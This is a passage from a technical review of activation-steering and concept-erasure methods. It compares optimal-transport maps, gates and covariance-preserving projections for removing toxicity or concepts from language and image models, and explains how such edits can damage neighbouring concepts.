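The rows of $P$ must sum to the target weights $w_A$ and its columns to the reference weights $w_B$. A small $\lambda$ gives a plan close to the one with the lowest transport cost, while a large $\lambda$ spreads each cluster's mass over many destinations. Abdullaev and colleagues chose this version for its smooth matches and numerical stability.

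Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the solution has the form $P_{ij} = u_i M_{ij} v_j$, where $M_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}$. The only unknowns are the two lists of scaling factors, $u$ and $v$. Sinkhorn iterations find them by starting with $v$ equal to 1 everywhere and alternating two updates:

$$u \leftarrow \frac{w_A}{M v}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{w_B}{M^\top u}.$$

The division is entry by entry. The first update corrects the row sums, and the second corrects the column sums, which makes the row sums wrong again. This error shrinks with each round, and the algorithm stops when $v$ hardly changes.

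The choice of $\lambda$ matters even with two clusters. If $\lambda$ is 54, the median of the four costs in the example, 86% of the first cluster's mass goes to $(0,2)$ and 14% to $(10,-2)$. Its average destination is about $(1.36, 1.46)$, so the cluster moves almost as far sideways as up. With $\lambda = 0.54$, almost all of its mass goes to $(0,2)$. As $\lambda$ grows, the average destination of each cluster approaches the overall reference mean, $(5,0)$.

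At run time, CHaRS blends the shifts and gives more weight to clusters near the activation. The edit, with strength $\alpha$, is

$$\hat T_\alpha(x) = x + \alpha \sum_{i,j} \frac{P_{ij}\, k(x,a_i)}{\sum_{r,s} P_{rs}\, k(x,a_r)}\, v_{ij}, \qquad k(x,a_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-a_i|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This kernel replaces the theory's probability $p(k \mid x)$. Neighbouring activations get similar shifts, which avoids the sudden jump that occurs when a classifier picks the map. But depending on the bandwidth $\sigma$, the weights can be spread much more evenly across clusters than the true probabilities.

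Abdullaev and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median squared distance from the activation to the centroids. For an activation at $(0,0)$, the squared distances are 0 and 100, so the median is 50. Taken literally, the formula gives the two clusters almost equal weight, and even the sharp plan moves the activation up by only 0.02. *One Vector or Many?* reports that the released code instead divides each squared distance by the median, which gives the nearer cluster 88% of the weight. The sharp plan then moves the activation up by 1.52, and the blurred plan with $\lambda = 54$ moves it by $(1.03, 1.11)$. The exact mixture map would move it by $(0,2)$.

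A low-rank variant, CHaRS-PCT, removes some of the variation between the shifts. It computes their average under the plan, $\bar v$, finds the principal components of the deviations from $\bar v$, and keeps only the largest ones. There are at most $2K-2$ components, because each deviation is a difference between a centred reference centroid and a centred target centroid, and each set of $K$ centred centroids spans at most $K-1$ dimensions. In the example, the sharp plan's shifts are $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, so a single component describes them completely.

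These approximations weaken the link with optimal transport. Even if both clouds were exact Gaussian mixtures, CHaRS would not guarantee that the edited activations followed the reference distribution, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

### Toxicity and image style

Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on toxic text with the layer-by-layer procedure from AcT. They scored continuations of 1,000 prompts with a toxicity classifier and with Llama 3 8B Instruct as a judge.

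| Model | Edit | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, judge | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| | AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| | CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| | AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| | CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
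| | AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| | CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS left less toxicity than AcT in all three models. Measured by the classifier, toxicity was 36% lower in Llama and 43% lower in Qwen, but the smaller difference in Gemma is within the variation between runs. The low-rank variant did about as well on the classifier and slightly better with the judge, which rated 3.47%, 4.47% and 4.37% of its outputs as toxic. Abdullaev and colleagues suggest that dropping the smaller components reduces the noise that builds up across layers.

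CHaRS slightly harmed general ability. In every model tested, it had a higher perplexity on Wikipedia and a lower MMLU score than both AcT and the unedited model, although the CHaRS paper states that it does no harm relative to either. Some of its advantage on toxicity may come from a stronger edit, because the table compares the methods at one setting each, not at settings that harm general ability equally.

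The image experiments used FLUX.1 Dev, with maps fitted on 512 captions with and without style words. They tested two styles on 60 other captions. CHaRS produced the "cyberpunk" style most reliably at a strength of 0.8, while AcT needed more strength and lost more similarity to the caption. In a separate comparison, 44 people judged pairs of images from the two methods.

| Question | Preferred CHaRS, cyberpunk | Preferred CHaRS, sketch |
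|---|---|---|
| Which image matches the style better? | 54.3% | 78.9% |
| Which image matches the caption better? | 59.8% | 63.1% |

CHaRS also produced images perceptually closer to a reference image in the style, with a distance of 0.67 against 0.70 for cyberpunk and 0.69 against 0.74 for sketch. Its style advantage is convincing for sketch but slight for cyberpunk.

One published example shows that an edit can change more than style. The caption describes a man standing in front of a few horses on the street, and as the cyberpunk edit gets stronger, cars replace the horses. Abdullaev and colleagues count this as preserving the meaning because horses and cars are both means of transport. If the goal is to change only the style, however, the replacement damages another concept.

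### How much the clusters add

The toxicity experiments compared CHaRS with AcT but not with the difference in means, which CHaRS reduces to when $K = 1$. AcT had performed no better than a mean shift on toxic text, so a gain over AcT doesn't show that several clusters are better than one.

*One Vector or Many?* made the missing comparison in October 2026, using Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B. The study fitted each map on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and edited one layer halfway through the model. Each model then continued 3,000 toxic prompts for up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. A toxicity classifier scored the continuations, and a separate language model measured their perplexity.

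The study begins with an identity that limits what the transport plan can do. Let $D_i$ be the displacement from target centroid $a_i$ to the average of its destinations, and let $p_i$ be that cluster's share of the target activations. For every plan with the right row and column sums,

$$\sum_i p_i D_i = m_2 - m_1.$$

The right-hand side is the difference in means. The weighted average of the starting points is the target mean, and the weighted average of the end points is the reference mean because every reference cluster receives exactly its own share of the mass. In the two-cluster example, the displacements average to zero under both the sharp plan, which gives $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, and the blurred plan, which gives $(1.36, 1.46)$ and $(-1.36, -1.46)$.

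If $w_i(x)$ is the weight that the kernel gives to cluster $i$ for an activation $x$, the edit at strength 1 moves $x$ by

$$(m_2 - m_1) + \sum_i \big(w_i(x) - p_i\big) D_i.$$

The plan can therefore make a clustered map differ from the difference in means only where the kernel's weights differ from the cluster sizes.

The kernel weights were almost equal under the default settings in the CHaRS code, which average each text's activations before clustering and use four clusters, with $\lambda$ equal to the median cost. But at run time the edit acts on single tokens, which lie far from all four cluster averages and at nearly the same distance from each. For a typical token, the largest kernel weight was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The average shift differed from the difference in means by at most 2.7% of its length, and at strength 2 the two edits produced identical text for about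 half of the prompts.

*One Vector or Many?* also ran the original authors' code at every layer and compared CHaRS with the version of AcT that only shifts the mean. In both models and at both strengths, the two methods met the test's standard for equivalence, which was a difference of less than 10% in toxicity and 2% in perplexity. This is strong evidence that the clusters added little in these runs, but it doesn't settle whether the original results hold. The study used smaller models than the two with the largest published gains, and its edits raised Gemma's perplexity on neutral text by about 25%, far more than in the published experiments, which measured perplexity on Wikipedia.

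Other settings made the clusters matter more. A "selective" map clustered individual tokens into 32 groups, used a $\lambda$ 100 times smaller relative to the median cost, and narrowed the kernel so that nearby clusters dominated. A control map used the same clusters and plan but a wide kernel that ignored cluster sizes. It gave every token nearly the same shift, in a slightly different direction from the difference in means. The table shows toxicity at strength 3 relative to a difference in means fitted on the same kind of activations, and perplexity relative to that difference in means at the strength that gives equal toxicity.

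| Map | Toxicity, Gemma | Perplexity, Gemma | Toxicity, Granite | Perplexity, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant control | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

The selective map with 32 clusters clearly beat the difference in means only at high strengths. At strength 1, the gap in toxicity was within chance. The advantage also held under two other classifiers on Granite, but under only one of them on Gemma. At strength 3, every map raised perplexity on non-toxic prompts by 23% to 37%.

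The control makes the result hard to interpret. On Gemma, a nearly constant shift achieved most of the reduction in toxicity, so at least part of the gain doesn't require treating activations differently from one another. The selective map's remaining advantage on Gemma could be chance, but on Granite it did much better than the nearly constant shift. The study didn't test a single vector equal to the selective map's average shift, which is the obvious next control.

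The clusters also do not correspond closely to different forms of toxicity, such as threats and insults. Most of the largest clusters contained function words and other common words, while those with the longest displacements contained profanity, slurs and broken strings of characters. The clusters mostly reflect a token's role in the text, whereas the original motivation was that a concept takes different forms in different contexts.

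The study also found that a selective map produced text full of repeated fragments at strength 3 when the plan was blurred by setting $\lambda$ back to the median cost. Only 53% of the four-word sequences in Gemma's continuations were distinct, compared with about 90% for the difference in means. This may be because, as in the two-cluster example, a blurred plan sends every cluster towards the same point. Each displacement then gains a large sideways part, which a narrow kernel passes on to the activation. The sideways part was about twice as long under the blurred plan, but the study didn't test whether it caused the repetition.

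### Matching clusters without transport

A sharp plan worked better than a blurred one, but *One Vector or Many?* didn't compare it with other sharp ways to match clusters. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one such alternative. It ignores transport cost and chooses the one-to-one matching whose directions have the highest average pairwise cosine. Finding this matching exactly is NP-hard, but with two to six clusters a computer can try every matching. At run time, the method picks one direction for each input instead of blending several. One version uses the nearest cluster's direction, and the other uses the direction that best aligns with the activation.

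On TruthfulQA, Wang and colleagues calculated a score by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Across six language models, their method improved this score by an average of 9.9% over the best edit that treats every input alike. This is more direct evidence for using several directions than the comparison of CHaRS with AcT, although the method also had an extra setting to tune, the number of clusters.

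Agreement between directions can be a poor guide to which clusters should be matched. In the two-cluster example, the vertical matching gives the directions $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, and the crossed matching gives $(10,-2)$ and $(-10,2)$. The two directions are exactly opposite in both matchings, so this criterion can't distinguish the matchings. Transport cost can, because it is 4 for the vertical matching and 104 for the crossed one.

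### Clustered maps in quantized models

Many deployed models are quantized, meaning their weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the activations slightly, and a clustered map has more parts to disturb than a single vector: its centroids, plan and kernel weights. *One Vector or Many?* tested two common formats, INT8 with eight bits per weight and NF4 with four.

The identity for the displacements limits the effect on maps whose kernel weights take cluster sizes into account. Refitting such maps on the NF4 models with a wide kernel changed their average shift by 11% to 13% of its length, about as much as the difference in means did. With INT8, the change was only 2% to 3%. Without cluster sizes in the weights, the map was unstable even at full precision, and restarting k-means from a different random seed changed the average shift by 12% to 29%.

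The selective map kept its advantage after quantization. At strength 3, it left 29% to 46% less toxicity than the difference in means on Gemma and 56% to 60% less on Granite. The map may not need to be refitted after quantization. On the NF4 models, a selective map fitted at full precision did not leave significantly more toxicity than one fitted on the quantized model, and the confidence intervals limit any extra toxicity to 14% of what the difference in means leaves. However, quantizing to NF4 made unedited Granite 12% more toxic.

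## Why the cheapest map can still damage neighbouring concepts

Researchers often choose a least-cost map because they expect it to be gentle on everything except the target concept. That expectation rests on three premises:

1. The map moves the target concept's activations as little as possible.
2. An activation that moves only a short distance keeps its other information.
3. The map acts only on the target concept's activations.

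If all three held, the edit would remove only the cat from a sentence about a cat and leave a sentence about a lynx unchanged, but each can fail.

### The minimum depends on the maps and the data

A least-cost map minimizes transport cost only among the maps its designers allowed. For the two overlapping classes on a line, the minimum transport cost of erasing the class is 5 if the editor can use a separate map for each class, and 9 if the same affine map must be used for both.

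The map is also optimal only between the distributions that the editor estimated, and may not be optimal between those the network produces at run time. *SAKE* fits the Gaussian optimal map to activations from about 100 paraphrases of a fact. These are too few for the sample covariances to be invertible, so the method regularises them by adding a constant to their diagonals. In any direction that neither sample covers, both regularised covariances equal that constant, so the map's matrix acts as the identity and the map only shifts activations by the difference in means. This happens in most directions, because a few hundred activations can cover at most a few hundred directions.

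The choice of reference sentences can also cause damage that no map can avoid. If the cat sentences come from pet blogs and the reference sentences come from news reports, the edited activations have to match those of news reports in every respect, including tone. The tweets that Singh and colleagues used had this problem when dialect and sentiment were strongly correlated.

### A short move can remove another concept

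Some concepts are separated by only small differences in activations. Suppose lynx and tiger sentences differ by 0.2 in one coordinate, while sentence length spreads activations over a range of 10 in another. Moving an activation by 0.2 along the first coordinate can then make a lynx sentence look like a tiger sentence, while moving it by 2 along the second makes the sentence look only slightly longer.

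The example that showed LEACE's advantage over plain deletion can also show this weakness. LEACE sent $(x, y)$ to $(y, y)$ and deletion sent it to $(0, y)$, with LEACE's average squared displacement half that of deletion. Suppose a later layer computes $y - x$ to detect a neighbouring concept, and this neighbour is correlated with the second coordinate but not with the first. After LEACE, the layer computes $y - y = 0$ for every input, so it can no longer detect the neighbour. After deletion, it computes $y$, which has the same covariance with the neighbour as $y - x$ had before the edit.

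Measuring distance by the layer's output doesn't help. LEACE changes $y - x$ by an average squared amount of 1, and deletion changes it by 2. LEACE therefore minimises the disturbance even by this measure, yet it removes everything the layer could detect. Both are possible because the signal is weak, so removing it changes the output only slightly.

This is consistent with the experiment in which LEACE harmed LLaMA's predictions far less than SAL did. A small displacement can limit the average damage across everything the later layers compute without protecting any particular concept.

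### The map also moves neighbours

The transport problem does not specify what happens to activations outside the target cloud. When Singh and colleagues applied the Gaussian optimal map in GPT-2, it did much more damage without a gate than with one. AcT edits only values within a limited range, but this protects only distant activations. A lynx value of 2.5 lies between the cat values 1 and 3, so AcT still moves it.

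A gate can reduce this damage, but only as far as it separates the two concepts. Suppose activations are single numbers, and the target and neighbour follow Gaussians with means 0 and 2, each with variance 1. Without a gate, an edit that subtracts 4 shifts both concepts' activations by 4.

Now let the gate multiply the shift by the probability that the activation belongs to the target. If both concepts are equally common, that probability is

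$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2x-2}}.$$

An activation at the neighbour's centre moves by 0.48, while one at the target's centre moves by 3.52. The difference is smaller when averaged over the whole clouds, because many neighbouring activations lie closer to the target than their centre does.

| Gate | Average move, target | Average move, neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Probability of being the target | 3.10 | 0.90 |
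| Edit only values below 1 | 3.37 | 0.63 |

The last row uses the best classifier, which still misclassifies 16% of each concept's activations. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. Sparing 99% of neighbouring activations leaves 63% of the target unedited, while editing 99% of the target also edits 63% of the neighbours. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no gate based only on the activation can improve on this trade-off.

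With a gate, there is also no longer a guarantee that the edited activations will follow the reference distribution. With the cut-off at 1, the 16% of target activations left unedited stay above 1, where a reference centred at $-4$ has almost no mass, so a probe could easily find them.

Two of the remedies below, SAKE and a method called COBRAS, combine transport with a gate. An editor can also add a term to a transport objective that penalises moving neighbours. SPLINCE, CARE and MANCE are alternatives to transport, although SPLINCE still minimises squared displacement.

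### Deciding which inputs to edit

SAKE applies the transport map only if the Euclidean distance between the prompt's embedding and the centre of SAKE's example prompt embeddings is below a threshold. Because this test uses the whole prompt, it may separate concepts that overlap in a single activation.

The main test used 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of invented changes to facts. The table compares SAKE with ROME, which changes the model's weights. The last column shows how well the model kept its original behaviour on unrelated prompts.

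| Model | Method | New fact, original prompt | New fact, paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.6% | 73.7% | 82.7% |
| | SAKE | 97.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 99.95% | 68.2% | 93.5% |
| | SAKE | 97.7% | 82.0% | 85.6% |

SAKE carried the new fact over to paraphrases much better, but in Llama 2 it disturbed unrelated prompts more. A second dataset tested closer neighbours, with prompts about the same subject but a different fact, such as a singer's birthplace after an edit to the singer's employer. SAKE scored only 58% on preserving these answers in GPT-2 XL and 57% in Llama 2. (ROME did worse, at 39% and 30%, and inconsistencies in the dataset may have lowered the scores.)

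With the same scope test, replacing the difference in means with the Gaussian optimal map raised success on paraphrases from 35% to 85% in GPT-2 XL and from 41% to 82% in Llama 2, so the gain came from transport. The comparison leaves out preservation scores because they depend mainly on the scope test, a distance threshold that protected the neighbouring concepts in both edits.

That threshold needs tuning because a larger value catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts, and the best value differed between datasets. The method also needs new example prompts for every fact, although 50 per fact were enough for good results.

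Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, derived a gate from the transport plan. Their method, COBRAS, treats activations as points on a sphere, because activations in the same layer have nearly the same length. It then solves a Schrödinger bridge problem, which means finding random paths from the target distribution to the reference that depart as little as possible from Brownian motion. With finite samples, this becomes an entropic transport problem like the one in CHaRS, with a cost based on squared angles. Sinkhorn iterations give a scaling factor $\varphi_j$ for each target example $a_j$ and $\psi_i$ for each reference example $b_i$.

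At run time, COBRAS moves an activation in small steps towards nearby reference examples and away from nearby target examples. The gate first checks whether there are any examples nearby. It calculates

$$u(x) = -\log\left[\sum_j \varphi_j K(x, a_j)\, \sum_i \psi_i K(x, b_i)\right],$$

where the kernel $K$ shrinks as the angle between two activations grows. A large $u$ means that the prompt lies far from the examples. If $r(x)$ is the share of calibration prompts with a lower $u$, the gate multiplies the strength of the edit by

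$$g(x) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1 - r(x)}{1 - p}\right\}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, a prompt with a larger $u$ than 85% of the calibration prompts gets half the usual edit. COBRAS calculates this once, at the last token of the prompt, and keeps the value for the whole answer.

Dalili and colleagues fitted the edit on TruthfulQA and measured how far the gate stayed open on other tasks. Natural Questions and TriviaQA are closer neighbours of TruthfulQA than GSM8K is, because they contain factual questions and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

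| Prompts | Gate opening, Llama 3.1 8B | Gate opening, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Natural Questions | 49.9% | 15.9% |
| TriviaQA | 30.5% | 25.1% |
| GSM8K | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 0.0% | <0.1% |

The gate protects distant tasks almost perfectly and near ones much less well, as expected from the overlap argument. The distant tasks may have been easier to recognise partly because their prompts had a different format from the TruthfulQA prompts, and not only because their subject matter differed.

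Raising $p$ keeps the gate open for more inputs. In Llama, increasing $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 62.1% to 66.3%. But accuracy fell from 66.9% to 60.3% on Natural Questions and from 49.7% to 43.6% on GSM8K. The unedited model scored 67.1% and 48.7% on those two tasks. The losses were much smaller in Mistral, and Qwen 2.5 7B had none.

A simpler gate, which uses only the distance to the nearest target examples, also worked. Dalili and colleagues added it to COBRAS and three other steering methods in Llama. Accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU stayed close to that of the unedited model, but the gate lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. This kind of protection therefore doesn't require a transport plan. COBRAS slowed text generation by 32%, or by 7% with fewer examples and steps.

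### Penalising movement of retained examples

SAKE's formal objective requires the map to leave every activation outside the target distribution exactly where it is. A softer version adds a penalty for moving examples that the editor wants to keep. Let $S$ be the intended transport map from the target distribution $\mu$, and let $\rho$ be the distribution of retained activations. The editor then looks for the map $T$ that minimises

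$$\int |T(x) - S(x)|^2\, d\mu(x) + \beta \int |T(x) - x|^2\, d\rho(x).$$

The first term asks for the edit and the second asks for nothing to happen to the neighbours, with $\beta$ setting the balance. If $T$ can take any shape and both distributions have densities, we can minimise the sum separately at each point, which gives

$$T(x) = \frac{\mu(x)\,S(x) + \beta\,\rho(x)\,x}{\mu(x) + \beta\,\rho(x)}.$$

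In the example with means 0 and 2, setting $\beta = 1$ produces exactly the probability gate. The penalty is therefore a way to learn a gate from examples, and the overlap limits it in the same way.

Simple maps can't reproduce this curve. The best shift moves everything by 2, which makes only half the intended edit to the target and still damages the neighbour, for a total penalised cost of 8. The best affine map is $T(x) = 2x - 3$, which moves the target's centre by 3 and the neighbour's by 1. Its cost is 4, not far above the gate's 3.6, but it doubles the spread of both clouds.

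AcT, LinEAS and CHaRS have no such penalty, so their results don't show how well it would work. The nearest evidence is the gate in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, which needed a similar one. A penalty on retained examples also protects only the concepts those examples represent, so it won't protect the lynx if the editor leaves it out. This is one reason some image-generator methods choose anchors near the target's boundary.

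### Preserving a correlated concept

If the editor has labels for a neighbouring concept, the edit can preserve that concept's covariance with the activations. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, extended LEACE in this way. (They called the method SPLICE in an early version; it is now known as SPLINCE.) Let $\Sigma_{XA}$ hold the covariances of the activation's coordinates with the target concept and $\Sigma_{XB}$ those with the neighbour. For centred activations, SPLINCE finds the matrix $P$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}|Px - x|^2$ subject to

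$$P\,\Sigma_{XA} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{XB} = \Sigma_{XB}.$$

LEACE imposes only the first condition. In the whitened space, it projects at right angles, whereas SPLINCE tilts the projection to keep the neighbour's directions fixed.

In the example with the layer that computes $y - x$, only one matrix meets both conditions. It sends $(x, y)$ to $(0, y)$, which is the plain deletion that moved activations twice as far as LEACE but left the neighbour detectable. The direction of the covariance matters as well as its size. LEACE changes the neighbour's covariance from $(0, c)$ to $(c, c)$, which is larger, but the layer's output then has zero covariance with the neighbour. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* states more generally that preserving only the size of the covariance is a weaker requirement than SPLINCE's.

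The advantage disappears if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL then lead to the same predictions, because they discard the same directions. The choice of method matters when the later layers stay fixed, as in a working language model, or when the new classifier is regularised.

Holstege and colleagues tested fixed layers by editing the last layer of three Llama models. Each profession in the prompts had one score for gender stereotypes ("plumber" suggests a man) and another for factual gender ("waitress" means a woman). They wanted to stop stereotypes from influencing whether the model continued with "he" or "she", while keeping the influence of facts. Each cell gives the factor by which the odds of "he" change per unit of the stereotype score, then the factor for the factual score.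 A factor of 1 means no influence.

| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59; 15.71 | 0.80; 5.90 | 0.85; 12.14 | 0.79; 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84; 20.20 | 0.84; 4.81 | 0.88; 16.32 | 0.81; 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98; 19.02 | 0.87; 3.50 | 0.88; 7.68 | 0.82; 13.43 |

All three edits removed most of the stereotype effect. LEACE moves activations the least, but it weakened the factual effect in every model, by well over half in Llama 3. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect but still changed it. The effect rose by more than 50% in both Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3, so preserving a covariance inside the network doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same.

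The method also moves activations further as the neighbour's covariance direction gets closer to the target's. If the two directions are the same, no matrix can satisfy both conditions, and if they are similar, the projection has to tilt sharply. In the two-coordinate example, if the neighbour's covariance pointed along $(10, 1)$, close to the target's direction, $(1, 0)$, SPLINCE would send $(x, y)$ to $(10y, y)$, with an average squared displacement of 82. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method can distort activations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

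### Protecting a subspace

An editor may have a few examples of concepts to keep but not a label for every activation. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, use such examples to erase concepts from an image generator. The generator's cross-attention layers compute a "value" vector for each token in the prompt. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the value vector $t$ of the target concept and removes the component along $t$ from each of the prompt's value vectors. But $t$ for "Snoopy" also contains whatever Snoopy shares with other cartoon characters, so the edit can damage those characters too.

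Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, changes the direction. It stacks the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts as the rows of a matrix $B$ and calculates

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t, \qquad v' = v - \delta\, \frac{\langle d, v\rangle}{\langle d, d\rangle}\, d.$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the retained concepts share. The gate $\delta$ opens when $v$ is similar to $t$. When $\gamma$ is large, the method reduces to AdaVD.

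Suppose the first coordinate represents cartoon style and the second represents Snoopy. The target is $t = (1,1)$, the only retained concept is $(1,0)$, and the gate is fully open. AdaVD moves the retained concept to $(0.5, -0.5)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $d$ points along $(1,3)$, and CARE moves the retained concept only to $(0.9, -0.3)$. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the retained concept stops moving, while the target goes to $(1,0)$ and loses only its Snoopy component.

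*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the protection exact. It takes the operator that deletes the target's subspace and finds the closest one that leaves every vector in the retained subspace unchanged. If $P_F$ projects onto the target's subspace and $P_R$ onto the retained one, the result is

$$x \mapsto x - P_F(I - P_R)\,x.$$

In the Snoopy example, this leaves $(1,0)$ unchanged but only shortens the target to $(0.5, 0.5)$ without changing its direction, so the guarantee for the neighbour weakens the erasure.

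Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. They measured erasure by how well images matched the erased concept's name, and damage by FID, which compares images of other concepts before and after the edit. Lower is better for both. When they erased Snoopy, the match score was 19.4 with CARE and 20.3 with AdaVD. FID was also lower with CARE, at 4.4 against 5.7 for Mickey Mouse and 2.0 against 2.3 for dogs. But when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE left Mickey more recognisable, with a match score of 22.6 against AdaVD's 19.9.

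In one of their tests, $\gamma$ behaved more like a switch than the continuous trade-off between erasing and preserving that they describe. The table shows a smaller experiment that erased Bruce Lee and measured the damage to Tom Cruise.

| $\gamma$ | Match, Bruce Lee | FID, Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 |
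| AdaVD | 18.95 | 11.72 |

At settings up to 0.10, CARE hardly erased anything, and the score stayed close to the unedited model's score of about 31. At 0.20, it erased Bruce Lee about as well as at any higher setting. An editor would have to find the setting where this jump occurs separately for each concept.

The choice of retained concepts matters even more for close neighbours. The worst set was made up of concepts closely related to the target. It gave a match score of 22.88 and an FID of 9.98, against 17.19 and 6.53 for the set that Upman and colleagues normally use. They explain that related concepts share the target's own direction, so protecting them also protects the target. That accounts for the weaker erasure but not for the greater damage to Tom Cruise. Listing the nearest neighbours as concepts to keep is the obvious choice, but it can make both erasure and preservation worse.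 CARE is at least quick to try, since it takes 1.2 seconds to prepare and adds less than 1% to the time per image.

### Staying close to natural activations

All of these methods need the editor to know something about what to protect. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tries to do without that knowledge. It assumes that a network's activations on ordinary inputs lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. If so, edits that stay near this surface should do less harm to other concepts, including unlabelled ones.

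MANCE trains a nonlinear probe for the target concept and, for each activation, finds the direction that would change the probe's prediction fastest. It then finds the activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations and computes the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies within these local directions, giving more weight to those with more natural variation. MANCE moves the activation in the resulting direction by at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to its neighbours. It repeats this for many rounds, retraining the probe every eight rounds. It doesn't use a reference distribution or solve a transport problem. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second projection that reduces differences in covariance.

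Avitan and colleagues compared methods under the same limit on how much accuracy a control concept could lose. They tested 13 language models on gender in biographies, with profession as the control. MANCE++ reduced a new nonlinear probe to chance in 3 models when profession could lose at most 1 point, and in 12 when it could lose up to 5. Obliviator, the earlier nonlinear method, succeeded in none at either limit.

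Another experiment erased 40 attributes, such as smiling, from a vision model's activations for photographs of faces. MANCE++ stayed within a 1-point limit for 39 of the 40 targets when the controls were the five least correlated attributes, but for only 19 when they were the five most correlated. Following the manifold helps, but correlated concepts are still hard to protect.

An ablation by Avitan and colleagues seems to test directly whether short moves are harmless. They removed the manifold constraint and used MANCE++'s average step size, $\lambda = 29.31$, for every activation. Across 39 combinations of model and concept, a probe still scored 6 to 10 points above chance with this version, compared with 0 to 1.6 points for MANCE++, and this version exceeded the damage limits more often. They attribute the difference to the direction of the move.

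The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because equal values of $\lambda$ don't mean equal distances. MANCE subtracts $\lambda$ times the activation's component along the chosen direction. Suppose two activations may each move by at most 1, and their components are 0.02 and 1. MANCE would use $\lambda = 50$ for the first and $\lambda = 1$ for the second. If the ablation followed the same rule but used the average $\lambda$, 25.5, for both, it would move the second activation by 25.5 instead of 1. The unconstrained version may therefore have done more damage partly because it moved some activations much further. A cleaner test would move each activation the same distance in both versions.

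MANCE is also slow for an erasure method. Erasing gender took about eight minutes on a current data-centre GPU, compared with seconds for LEACE, because MANCE searches for each activation's neighbours and analyses their variation in every round. Its estimate of the manifold is least reliable where natural activations are sparse, which is presumably the case for rare concepts.

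## Replacing a concept in an image generator

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps to produce an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into one embedding per token, and cross-attention layers let every part of the image draw on those embeddings at each step. These layers multiply each embedding $c$ by learned projection matrices, so the prompt affects the image through products such as $Wc$. An editor can change the embedding, the projection matrices or the whole denoising network.

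Whichever of these the editor changes, the model still has to draw something when the prompt mentions a cat. Even an empty prompt produces an image. The editor therefore has to choose what takes the cat's place, and most training losses make the choice explicit. If $\epsilon$ is the noise that the original model predicts and $\epsilon'$ is the edited model's prediction, a typical loss is

$$|\epsilon'(c_e) - \epsilon(c_r)|^2 + |\epsilon'(c_n) - \epsilon(c_n)|^2.$$

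Here $c_e$ is the embedding of the target concept and $c_r$ is the embedding of its replacement, which supplies the reference. The second term preserves a neutral concept $c_n$, such as "a photo". Many methods also use this neutral concept as the reference for every target.

### How the reference affects other concepts

An early method called TIME, which edits only the projection $W$, shows why the choice of reference could matter. It looks for a new matrix $W'$ that sends the target to $Wc_r$ while staying close to $W$, with a weight $\lambda$ on the change. For a single target, solving this problem shows that the output for any other embedding $n$ changes by

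$$W'n - Wn = \frac{c_e^\top n}{|c_e|^2 + \lambda}\; W(c_r - c_e).$$

The fraction is largest for embeddings that resemble the target, so the edit damages the target's neighbours most. The other factor grows as the reference gets further from the target in the layer's output. A nearby reference should therefore do less damage to every other concept. Methods that retrain the whole network don't follow this formula exactly, but experiments suggest the same pattern.

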